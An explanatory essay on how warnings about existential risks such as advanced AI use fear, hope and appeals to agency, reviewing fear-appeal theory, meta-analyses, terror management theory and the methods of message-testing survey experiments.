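# Hope and Agency in Existential-Risk Communication

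## What is the dispute over hope and agency in warnings of catastrophe?

Existential-risk communication is the practice of warning people about dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The warnings usually concern nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some climate campaigners describe global warming in the same terms. Most people who give such warnings want their listeners to act, but they disagree about how to persuade them, and particularly about how much to stress that people can still change the outcome.

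Two appeals made nearly eight years apart illustrate the dispute. In January 2019, in *Address at World Economic Forum*, the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg (2019) told political and business leaders at Davos that she did not want the hope adults felt they owed the young: "I don't want you to be hopeful. I want you to panic." She wanted them to feel the fear she felt every day, and then to act as they would if their house were on fire.

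Rob Wiblin, who works at the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, wrote *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (November 2026) for people who already feared an AI catastrophe but felt unable to do anything about it. He told them that one person's effect is modest but the public's combined effect could be enormous, probably larger than that of the AI companies, and he offered seven projects to join. Most Americans, Europeans and Australians, he wrote, already believe that AI development is moving dangerously fast, but few rank the issue among their top concerns. If they did, he argued, politicians would fear being blamed for a disaster, and the US government could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily, because only a few thousand experts have the know-how and the machines come from a handful of factories.

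Thunberg and Wiblin have more in common than their tone suggests. Thunberg seems to reject hope, but she also told Davos "We can still fix this" and said that the choice was up to her listeners and herself. Wiblin sounds more hopeful, but he didn't predict that all would be well. He claimed that the chances would be much higher if the public cared more. Explaining where the two differ requires defining some terms.

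### The terms

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A nuclear war from which civilisation never recovered would qualify. Bostrom did not count a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, however horrible, because humanity as a whole could recover. He also classed moderate global warming as recoverable. Much of the evidence on hope and fear comes from research on climate change, and many of the harms in those studies fall short of Bostrom's definition.

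P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that advanced AI causes such a catastrophe. Public figures have given numbers from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). These numbers are hard to compare because people differ on whether they mean the next decade or the next century, and on whether they assume that superintelligent AI gets built. Some people also factor in the efforts they expect others to make to prevent the disaster. A low estimate that includes those efforts may depend on many people working hard, so it isn't a reason for anyone to stop.

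A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a serious threat, as when a doctor tells a patient that smoking will kill him unless he quits. Health researchers often include a remedy in the definition. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 study of college students, describes fear appeals as messages that present a significant threat and recommend effective actions against it. Under that definition, a warning that only describes a catastrophe is an incomplete fear appeal.

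A hope appeal tries to persuade by describing a good outcome that people can reach: "If our town insulates its houses, we will have cleaner air and smaller bills." The textbook version also includes an action for people to take. In *Hope Appeals*, Amber Worthington describes the aim as arousing hope to get people to adopt a specific action.

An agency message tells people that they can still change the outcome, and sometimes how: "Your senator votes on the AI bill next month, and calls from voters could decide it." It can accompany either hope or fear. Wiblin gave one to readers who were already afraid.

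Whether an agency message succeeds, such as a campaign asking people to write to their legislators about AI, depends on what listeners come to believe about their own ability to act. Researchers divide that belief into three. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which collects research for climate campaigners, lists all three among the ingredients of a hopeful message in its summary of a dissertation on hope.

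- Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to do the recommended thing: "I could write that letter tonight."
- Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended thing would reduce the danger: "Letters like this lead to laws that make a disaster less likely."
- Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can succeed: "If enough of us write, we can get the law passed."

People can easily believe that they are able to take an action without believing that it would help. Almost anyone who can read a request to write a letter believes they could write it, but far fewer may believe that letters have any effect on whether humanity survives.

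### Four things a speaker can assert

Much of the quarrel over "hope" comes from running together claims that are logically separate. Someone who warns of a catastrophe can assert any of the following:

- The danger is great.
- People can reduce the danger.
- The audience can help to reduce it.
- Things will probably go well.

Only the last of these is optimism. The other three are consistent with each other and with a grim forecast. A campaigner might put the chance of catastrophe at 80% without an international treaty and 60% with one. She thinks a treaty has a 25% chance if the public stays quiet and a 50% chance if the public presses for it. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 75% with a quiet public (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60%) and 70% with an active one. She can honestly tell an audience that the danger is great, that people can reduce it and that the audience can help, while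 still expecting a catastrophe.

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can make all four assertions at once, because the danger is enormous even though survival is more likely. A person can also be optimistic without a sense of agency, for example by expecting engineers to solve the problem and seeing no role for anyone else.

Warnings differ in what they say about the danger, people's ability to reduce it, and the chance of success. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and other prominent figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories asserted that the danger was great, and the word "mitigating" presupposes that people can reduce it. They did not tell ordinary readers what to do or predict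 the outcome. Thunberg, speaking at Davos, gave her audience a part to play but expressed no optimism. She said that humanity most probably stood no chance unless people admitted that current systems had failed.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, came closer to the optimistic assertion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) professed a deep belief in "our ability to prevail" and in the same sentence asked readers to face the situation without illusions. Being able to prevail does not make success likely, just as a team can be able to win a match that it will probably lose. But listeners may well hear "we will" when a speaker says "we can", and much of the suspicion of hopeful messages comes from that misunderstanding.

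### The two positions

Those who want warnings to carry hope argue that frightened people who see no way to reduce a threat may try to reduce their fear instead, by changing the subject or deciding that the experts exaggerate. They may also become fatalistic, believing that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. The Climate Advocacy Lab points to a "hope gap" in US news coverage, which has focused more on the harms of warming than on possible solutions, and finds it unsurprising that many people feel helpless. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, since people can feel helpless about a hard problem regardless of how the news covers it. In *Hope as an enabler of climate change adaptation*, Mortreux, Barnett and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that hope can drive action where people have identified both goals and ways of reaching them. Amodei adds that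 the belief in inevitable doom is both false and self-fulfilling.

Critics also object to fear appeals for reasons other than paralysis. The political theorist Alison McQueen (2018) notes that fear appeals seemed likely to make climate change more salient, but that critics then attacked them as fear-mongering, hostile to democratic and civic values, and counterproductive. The democratic objection would apply even if a fear appeal worked perfectly. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) argued that blustering prophets of doom use up the public's responsiveness and make sensible work on the same risks look silly by association.

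Others think that reassurance does the damage. Their first objection is that it makes listeners complacent, so they do less because the danger now seems small or seems to be in somebody else's hands. Thunberg complained that people at Davos like to tell success stories. Some research supports the complaint. According to the review of earlier work in *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026), messages about attainable solutions can raise hope and support for policy, but messages about progress can weaken motivation when they make the problem look solved or leave out who is responsible for solving it. The same review distinguishes constructive hope, which rests on action still to be taken, from passive optimism.

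The second charge is that hopeful messages are dishonest, and it would stand even if they worked. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make this case in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website that responds to accusations of gloom. They argue that researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed, that current methods give people very little say over what future such AIs would steer toward, and that most of the possible futures are bad. If the argument is sound, a more cheerful version would be less accurate. A critic has to find a false premise, because the writers' mood has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

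Thunberg's defence of panic was more limited than the slogan. Three months after Davos, in *Speech at the European Parliament*, Thunberg (2019) agreed with the politicians who had told her that panic is a terrible idea, but made an exception for when it is necessary. A burning house, she said, requires some panic. At Davos in January 2020, she mentioned the warnings that telling people to panic was dangerous, and told her audience not to worry because she had tried it and it had led to nothing. The joke was aimed at the leaders in the room, but it fits neither camp's view well, because she reported neither paralysis nor action.

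The two positions are compatible as claims about psychology. Fear without a way to act may paralyse people, and reassurance may make them lazy. The complaint about paralysis applies to speakers who leave out what the audience can do, and the complaint about complacency applies mainly to speakers who imply that things will probably go well. A speaker seems to escape both by describing the danger, giving the audience a way to help reduce it and offering no rosy forecast, which is roughly what Thunberg and Wiblin each did. The harder disagreement is over whether the audience can make a difference. If nothing an ordinary listener does would change the odds, then telling her that she can help is false reassurance, even without a forecast.

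### Why extinction is an unusual subject for persuasion

That problem is more severe for extinction than for the subjects on which most persuasion research developed. A vaccination campaign can point to people who caught the disease and people the vaccine protected. Warnings of human extinction have no such examples, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened, and one might leave no survivors to describe it or learn from it. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that humanity cannot manage such risks by trial and error, and he suspected that people's collective fear response is badly calibrated to threats they have never witnessed.

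Human extinction has never happened, which affects hope as much as fear. People normally judge response efficacy, or how well a remedy works, by the remedy's record. But the world's survival so far is weak evidence that any particular treaty or campaign saved it, because the catastrophe might not have happened anyway.

Audiences also bring existing assumptions about extinction to a warning. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) recounts in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone believed humanity was indestructible. Torres uses the term "existential mood" for the answers that people in a given period take for granted about whether extinction is possible, how probable it is and whether it is inevitable. A warning that would startle people in one mood may only confirm the despair of those in another.

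In 2002, Bostrom thought that an aversion to a depressing topic might partly explain why so few people studied existential risk. By 2013 he thought gloom was probably not to blame, since plenty of people work on war and famine. He pointed instead to the topic seeming silly and impersonal. It has no identifiable victims, and its dangers appear to be "the responsibility of nobody in particular". If his later view is right, giving people a definite share of the responsibility would do more to address the neglect than making warnings more cheerful.

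Any one person can also do very little to reduce existential risk. A student who gets vaccinated protects herself, whatever other students do, but reducing existential risk is what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits, including those who contributed nothing, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Bostrom answered in 2013 that everybody can help in some way, and that the stakes make even tiny contributions worthwhile. He calculated that if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. (Bostrom's text gives ten billion, a hundred times more than these inputs yield.) The calculation may show that a very small effect is worth having, but it does little for a person who wants to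 feel that her letter matters, since nobody could notice a change of 10⁻⁸ in a probability.

A message about hope and agency in a catastrophe raises three separate questions. Does it lead people to do something they otherwise would not have done? Is it true, both about the danger and about what the audience can do? And is the hope it expresses reasonable, given what the speaker believes about the odds? A message can prompt action even if it is false, or fail to prompt any even if it is true, and a person may have good reason to hope for an outcome she thinks unlikely.

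## How could fear, hope and a sense of control lead people to act?

Research on health campaigns produced the idea that frightened people who see no way to reduce a danger will try to reduce their fear instead. The best-known version is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 to explain why some fear appeals fail. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, calls it the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today.

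### Witte's model

Witte held that a person who receives a warning first judges the threat and then the remedy. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies Witte's model to drivers. For example, a driver who sees a poster that shows a fatal crash and tells her to put her phone away would first judge the danger of a crash and then the advice about her phone.

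She first considers the threat's severity (how bad a crash would be) and her susceptibility to it (how likely she is to be in one). If the danger seems trivial or remote, she stops thinking about the poster before considering the remedy.

If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers the advice. She weighs whether putting the phone away would prevent a crash (response efficacy) and whether she could leave it alone for a whole journey (self-efficacy). If she answers yes to both, she puts the phone away, which Witte called danger control. If she answers no to either, she is still afraid and wants relief, so she tries to reduce the fear. She might decide that she texts safely, unlike other people, or she might look away from the message. Witte called this fear control.

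| | She trusts the remedy and her ability to use it | She doubts the remedy or her ability to use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat seems serious and close** | She reduces the danger | She reduces her fear |
| **The threat seems minor or remote** | She ignores the warning | She ignores the warning |

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, argued that fear itself leads people to reject a message, whereas beliefs about the threat and the remedy lead them to accept it. In this model, people switch from reducing the danger to reducing their fear when the threat starts to seem bigger than their ability to deal with it. If Witte was right, listeners who believe a warning of extinction would need unusual confidence in the remedy to act on it, because no threat is more severe.

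*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the same choice between controlling the danger and controlling one's fear to environmental risks as well as health risks, but most of the experiments are about health.

### Do fear appeals need a remedy?

Two groups of researchers have tested the prediction by meta-analysis, which means pooling the results of many earlier experiments. They came to different conclusions.

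*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. At 0.29, the average person who saw the frightening message scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement and 0.21 when it did not.

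Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguished a strong and a weak version of the claim that fear appeals need efficacy statements. In the strong version, a fear appeal without one backfires, while in the weak version it only works less well. Their results fit the weak version and contradict the strong one, and the researchers reported no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Yet ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short summary for communicators, still warns that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk.

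Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much more sceptical of fear. In the six studies they accepted, a threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). This is the pattern in the table above. *Reactions to threatening health messages* reports that, in the same meta-analysis, threat had a negative effect when efficacy was low, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Peters and colleagues advised campaigners to use threats only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. According to a later review, *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, fear appeals work only in rare circumstances.

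Much of this disagreement comes from which experiments each team included. Tannenbaum and colleagues included any experiment that varied how frightening the message was and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. They then checked which messages contained efficacy statements. Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour.

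A message with no efficacy statement can still reach people who trust the remedy. Most smokers, for example, already know that quitting would protect their lungs. Tannenbaum's figure of 0.21 therefore mixes people who already trusted the remedy with people who didn't. Suppose a frightening message has an effect of 0.3 on those who trust the remedy and −0.1 on those who don't. If three quarters of the participants trust it, the average effect is 0.2. That average hides the backfire among the remaining quarter, so the two teams' numbers could both be right.

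Some individual experiments in Tannenbaum's collection show the pattern Witte predicted. When Smalec and Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help, the frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when paired with a low-efficacy message and 1.40 when paired with a high-efficacy one, in groups of 22. Wong and Cappella found effects of −0.01 and 0.81, respectively, in much larger groups of smokers. But Wurtele and Maddux, who promoted exercise, got their largest effect (1.42) from a threat with no efficacy message.

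Results also depend on which outcome a study measures, since people change their attitudes more readily than their habits. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and in that study a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. But Tannenbaum and colleagues reported broadly consistent results when they analysed behaviour separately, so the choice of outcome alone can't explain the disagreement.

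Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons, excluding measures of attitudes. They coded separately whether each message said that the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether it said that the audience can carry it out (self-efficacy). Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the remedy works and 0.18 when they said nothing about it. Telling people that they were capable of the action made almost no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). This conflicts with an earlier review, *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, which concludes that information about self-efficacy is especially important.

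The null result for self-efficacy is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes mostly from comparing different experiments on different topics. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that varied information about self-efficacy and response efficacy independently and measured intentions or behaviour. Perhaps people already knew they could manage most of the recommended actions. Still, if response efficacy does matter more, warnings of extinction are at a disadvantage, because their remedies have no track record.

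Everyone in this debate accepts that fear works better alongside a remedy that people trust. They disagree about how fear affects people who have no such remedy. Tannenbaum's collection contains little evidence on this, since most of its samples concern health risks with familiar remedies. Someone hearing about an AI catastrophe for the first time is closer to the low-efficacy groups in Peters's six studies. Those studies are too few to establish that frightening such a person would backfire, but Tannenbaum's average is a poor reason to assume that it wouldn't.

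The psychological explanation is also less certain than Witte's sequence suggests. Only 71 of Tannenbaum's 248 samples measured whether people felt afraid, so in most experiments the sequence from message to fear to action is inferred. The most frightening messages also did not clearly do worse than moderate ones. In 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels of depicted fear, the difference was close to zero (−0.05), although the margin of error was wide enough to include a meaningful effect in either direction.

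### Hope as a motive

Witte's model does not include hope as a separate factor. In the model, a person who believes in the remedy acts, whatever she feels about the future. Other researchers have tried to explain what hope adds.

The psychologist C. R. Snyder, who developed his theory from the late 1980s, treated hope as a way of thinking about goals. It combines seeing routes to a goal, which he called pathways, with believing that one can start along those routes and keep going, which he called agency. A student who wants to become a doctor has hope in this sense if she can name the courses and exams she needs and feels able to get through them. If she knows the route but thinks she'll give up, she lacks agency, and if she feels determined but doesn't know where to apply, she lacks pathways.

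The two parts of hope in Snyder's theory overlap heavily with response efficacy and self-efficacy. But his questionnaire measures how hopeful people are in general. Even if hopeful people succeed more often, that wouldn't show that a campaign leaflet can make its readers hopeful.

In communication researcher Amy Chadwick's theory of persuasive hope, people feel hope when they judge that a future outcome is possible, that it matters, that it fits their goals and that it would make the future better. They can make all four judgements without doing anything themselves, so Chadwick's hope appeal has a second component that shows them what they can do to bring the outcome about. A message that describes only the good outcome may give people hope without a reason to act, which could make them complacent.

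Robin Nabi, who also studies communication, combined fear and hope in her work on emotional flow, the way feelings change as a message unfolds. A typical fear appeal describes the threat and then the remedy, so its audience may feel fear first and hope afterwards. Nabi proposed that this shift helps to persuade people because fear gets their attention and hope gives them a reason to keep paying attention and follow the advice.

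Nabi and Witte give leaflet writers nearly the same advice: describe the danger, then say what to do about it. They differ over why this works. In Witte's account, the message leads people to act because they believe in the remedy, and the feeling of hope may be a by-product. Nabi's account implies that the change of feeling, or emotional flow, should matter even among people with the same beliefs. The 2026 study of college students and HPV vaccination favours the explanation based on beliefs, because students' perceptions of the vaccine predicted their intention to get it better than emotional flow did. But one study of a familiar vaccine can't establish what hope does in a warning about extinction, a subject on which people have far fewer settled beliefs.

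### Do reminders of death make people stop listening?

Some communicators think extinction is the wrong subject for a public campaign, with or without hope. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, arguing that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover to their own lives. They also rely on terror management theory.

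The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed that theory in the 1980s. They proposed that people manage their fear of death by believing in a culture that will outlast them and by feeling that they are valuable members of it. If so, reminders of death should make people defend their existing worldview and self-esteem more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention but then lead most of them to dismiss it.

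The inference that people reject a warning because it mentions death goes well beyond the classic experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Abram Rosenblatt and others, best known for an experiment on municipal judges. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set a much higher bond for a woman accused of prostitution. If the result holds up, it is evidence that thoughts of death make people harsher towards those who break their moral rules.

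Terror management theory may not hold up. In Many Labs 4 (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment in which writing about their own death strengthened American students' preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Seventeen labs tested 1,550 people and could not reproduce the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Critics, including Pyszczynski, objected that an earlier version of the analysis had included labs with too few participants, and they found some effect after excluding those labs. The failure to reproduce one experiment doesn't refute the theory, but an effect this hard to reproduce in a laboratory is a weak basis for campaign strategy.

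Fear appeals are a more direct test of terror management theory, because many of them mention death. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked three of the theory's predictions and found support for none. Messages that mentioned death still moved people in the intended direction when researchers measured the outcome the same day (d = 0.16).

Messages that mentioned death seemed to work less well than messages that left it out, which had a same-day effect of 0.34. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted the two as equal because their margins of error overlap. That rule is cautious, and a direct comparison of the two averages would be statistically significant. But messages that mention death may differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint that mentioning death makes a message less effective, not that it leads people to reject the message outright.

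Some of Trippenbach's own examples also fit the theory badly. Trippenbach reports that public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories were about death, yet people paid attention. They also say that the 1983 film *The Day After* moved the public about nuclear war because viewers could relate it to Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. Both cases suggest that the trouble with AI extinction is how remote it is from people's experience. Extinction messages may well persuade poorly, as they did in Trippenbach's test on 1,063 people, but terror of death need not be the reason.

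### An AI warning, step by step

A nurse in Ohio might get this message from a campaign group: "AI companies are building systems that could kill everyone within ten years. Call your senator before Thursday and ask for a yes vote on the AI licensing bill."

The threat is as severe as it could be, but she may not feel susceptible to it. Although "everyone" includes her, she may think the scenario could only happen in a film. If so, Witte's model predicts that she will ignore the message and that encouragement about phone calls won't help. The campaign would first need to persuade her that the danger is real.

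If she does find it credible, perhaps because she has read that leading AI researchers share the worry, she becomes frightened and turns to the remedy. Her self-efficacy is high, because she has a phone and the call takes five minutes. Response efficacy depends on whether she thinks her call would influence the senator, the senator's vote would help pass the bill, and the law would prevent the catastrophe even if companies abroad carry on. If any of those steps seems hopeless, she may calm herself by deciding that the experts exaggerate, or that what will happen will happen.

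A campaign can't tell a nurse who never believed the warning from one who believed it and then talked herself out of it, because neither makes the call. More evidence of danger might persuade the first nurse but backfire with the second, who needs a reason to think that calling works. If it were true, the campaign could tell her that the senator changed position on an earlier bill after thousands of calls. Following Chadwick, it could also describe what she stands to gain, such as new medicines from AI systems that companies must prove safe before release.

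### When one person's action barely changes the risk

A theory developed for smoking and vaccination fits less well here, because the nurse can do almost nothing on her own to make herself safer. Suppose the bill would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8%, and 50,000 calls would raise the bill's chance of passing from 30% to 50%. Together the callers would reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which is a great deal when everyone's life is at stake, but each caller's average share would be 0.000008 of a percentage point.

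An honest campaign can tell a caller that she and the other callers together might change the outcome, but not that her own call will protect her the way a vaccine would. It has to rely largely on collective efficacy where a health campaign would rely on response efficacy, and the big meta-analyses of fear appeals did not examine collective efficacy.

The two reviews include few results on shared dangers, and those are weak or inconsistent. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 in 11 comparisons on environmental topics, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 in 13 samples on the environment and society. One small experiment in Tannenbaum's collection, by F. A. Powell in 1965, found an effect of 0.84 for a threat to the listener's family, 0.01 for a threat to the nation and −0.52 for a threat to the listener. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 people and could easily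 be noise, but the results still make it risky to assume that a threat is more persuasive when it affects more people.

The kind of action also matters. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they asked for something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), as when they asked for something people must keep doing, such as exercising (0.21). A single phone call is a one-time action, but reducing an existential risk probably takes years of political effort, which is more like exercising.

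Unlike self-efficacy, collective efficacy can give people less reason to act as it grows. A smoker who becomes more confident that he can quit has more reason to try, but a nurse who becomes more confident that the campaign for a bill will win may have less reason to join, because the bill would pass without her. If she is certain the campaign will lose, she also has no reason to join for the sake of the result. Her call makes the most sense when the campaign can win but might not.

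Even then, the nurse's own contribution remains tiny, so a belief about results may not be enough to make her call. People vote in national elections even though one vote almost never decides the result. Many vote because they think it is their duty, because their friends vote, or because they want to do their part. A campaign could appeal openly to those motives and tell her that 50,000 calls might get the bill passed and only 20,000 people have called so far.

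## How do researchers measure what a warning does?

The group campaigning for the AI licensing bill could test whether evidence that calls work would get people like the nurse to call. It could write one message that only describes the danger and another that also explains how callers changed the senator's mind on an earlier bill. It could then send both on the same day, choosing at random who gets which. If it sent one in March and the other in April, an AI accident in the news that April could produce more calls regardless of the message. Much of the evidence about hope and fear comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign messages to people who have agreed to answer questions.

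### A survey experiment, step by step

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a fairly typical study. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which messages lead people in the UK to defend protest rights. They wrote texts with five framings. Some warned that a basic right was under threat, for example, while others showed that protest works.

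Researchers recruited 3,493 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person to read one text. Random assignment gives every group roughly the same mix of ages, politics and prior opinions. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the texts must have caused the difference.

One group read a control text on an unrelated subject. This let the researchers compare the effect of each message with that of no message, as well as with that of the other message.

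Researchers who study emotions usually add a manipulation check, in which they ask readers how afraid or hopeful they feel. If a "hopeful" text left people no more hopeful than the control text did, researchers can't learn anything about hope from its failure to make people act. But they shouldn't use the check to decide what counts as a hopeful text. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe argued in 2003 that researchers should define messages by their content, not their effects. If they define a fear appeal as a message that frightens people, no fear appeal can fail to frighten, and campaigners never find out which gruesome posters don't scare people.

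Ostarek and colleagues measured attitudes to protest rights and willingness to act, and they counted how many people clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. Five framings and several outcomes allow dozens of comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, ten independent comparisons with no real effect have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The researchers preregistered the trial, putting their plan on record in advance, so readers can check whether the headline result is one they set out to test.

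Researchers also need to count the people who quit partway. If a text about extinction makes the most anxious readers quit, the responses of those who finish will understate how upsetting it was.

### How many people does it take?

Ostarek and colleagues found that texts showing that protest works raised the click rate by two percentage points. That would mean 20,000 more people clicking for every million reached, but an effect of this size is hard to detect.

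Imagine that 10% of people click after the control text and 12% after the message. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With 10% and 12%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group. A test of one message against a control text needs about 7,700 people, and a test of five messages needs about 23,000. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a rise of one point would take nearly 15,000 people per group.

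The number of people needed also depends on the baseline click rate. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes only about 760 people per group, because clicks vary less by chance when hardly anyone clicks. If the six groups in the protest trial were roughly equal, each had about 580 people. With groups of that size, an observed rise from 1% to 3% can be distinguished from chance, but a rise from 10% to 12% cannot.

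In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, Social Change Lab planned to test messages about AI harms on about 1,600 people across eight conditions, or at most 200 per group. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect an increase from a 10% baseline only if the rate doubles to 20%. Finding no difference between two messages would therefore be weak evidence that they work equally well.

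### Did the emotion do it?

Researchers can randomly assign the texts people read, but not the emotions they feel in response. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes a general form of this problem, in which the analyst randomises whole texts but wants to measure the effect of an underlying feature. A hopeful text about AI may also be shorter than a frightening one, or name a specific law. If more people sign a petition after reading the hopeful text, the reason could be its hopefulness, its length or its mention of the law.

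The problem remains when a language model rewrites the text to be more hopeful. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) altered single features of texts by intervening inside language models, and warned that related features are likely to change too. Their statistical correction reduces the resulting bias, though they tested it on partly simulated data.

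A simpler precaution is to write many texts for each emotion, so that their accidental features tend to cancel out. Ostarek and colleagues used more than 30 for each framing. But an average can hide differences between texts. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed an experiment with 20 scenarios about revealing someone's secret misdeed. On average, people found it more acceptable to tell when the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half of the scenarios showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who had cut himself on purpose, and Simonsohn suspected that people wanted to get him help, not to punish him. An average effect of "hope" could likewise come from a few texts that affect readers for some other reason.

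Even a well-established average effect is an unreliable guide to the next campaign. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The better option was typically more persuasive by about d = 0.2, but for 28 of the 30 choices, the plausible range of results in a new study included the other option doing better. These are differences between two persuasive messages, so they don't imply that persuasion itself is weak.

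To show that hope made people act, researchers often use mediation analysis. They estimate how much the message raised hope and how strongly hope is associated with action, then multiply the two. Suppose a message raises hope by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each extra point of hope is associated with a 0.1-percentage-point higher chance of signing a petition. Researchers would then attribute one percentage point of the message's effect to hope.

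Readers were randomly assigned to see the message, but their hopefulness afterwards was not randomly assigned, so the link between hope and signing may have another cause. Some readers may feel hopeful because they already belong to a campaign group, which also makes them more likely to sign. The analysis would then attribute the effect of membership to hope. Rohrer, Hünermund, Arslan and colleagues (2022), in *That’s a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, warn that such analyses succeed only under limited conditions, and that researchers who don't understand this problem may endorse conclusions that rest on unrealistic assumptions.

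Ostarek and colleagues report that two beliefs explain around 63% of the effect of their "protest works" texts: that protest can make a difference, and that the new laws could affect the reader personally. This is a reasonable hypothesis about why the texts worked, but the 63% figure assumes that no hidden causes influence both the beliefs and the outcome. The textbook chapter *Criticisms of Mediation* recommends randomising the mediator (here, the beliefs) as well as the text. This is very hard to do with hope, because any method of making people hopeful is another message or experience with features of its own.

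### Minutes later, and for pay

Most survey experiments measure their outcomes within minutes of the warning. A warning that alarms someone may no longer have any effect a few days later, when a campaign needs that person to attend a meeting.

A few researchers have followed people for longer. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* (2025), people who received moral arguments for climate action recorded civic or political climate action on 18 of 56 days, against 16 days in the control group. Participants logged their own actions, which could include talking to others about climate change. Someone who has just read a moral argument may log a conversation that someone in the control group wouldn't think to record. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) explains that the usual methods can give biased results when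 measurement errors differ between groups in this way. Researchers at Stanford intend to follow participants in their climate experiments for several years.

Paying participants creates a different problem. People on Prolific read to the end because they are earning money, whereas most people scroll past a campaign message. If a message raises the signing rate by 10 percentage points among those who read it, but only one person in fifty reads it, the overall rate rises by 0.2 points. A frightening message could outperform other messages among paid readers but do worse than them in a real campaign if it makes unpaid readers look away sooner.

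### From worry to action

Researchers can measure a warning's effect at several levels, from a change of opinion to a sacrifice.

| Outcome | Example for the AI bill | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived risk** | She says an AI catastrophe is likely | Whether she wants anything done about it |
| **Policy support** | She says she favours licensing | Whether she cares enough to act |
| **Stated intention** | She says she will call her senator | Whether she calls |
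| **Click or signature** | She signs a real petition | Whether she would give more than a minute |
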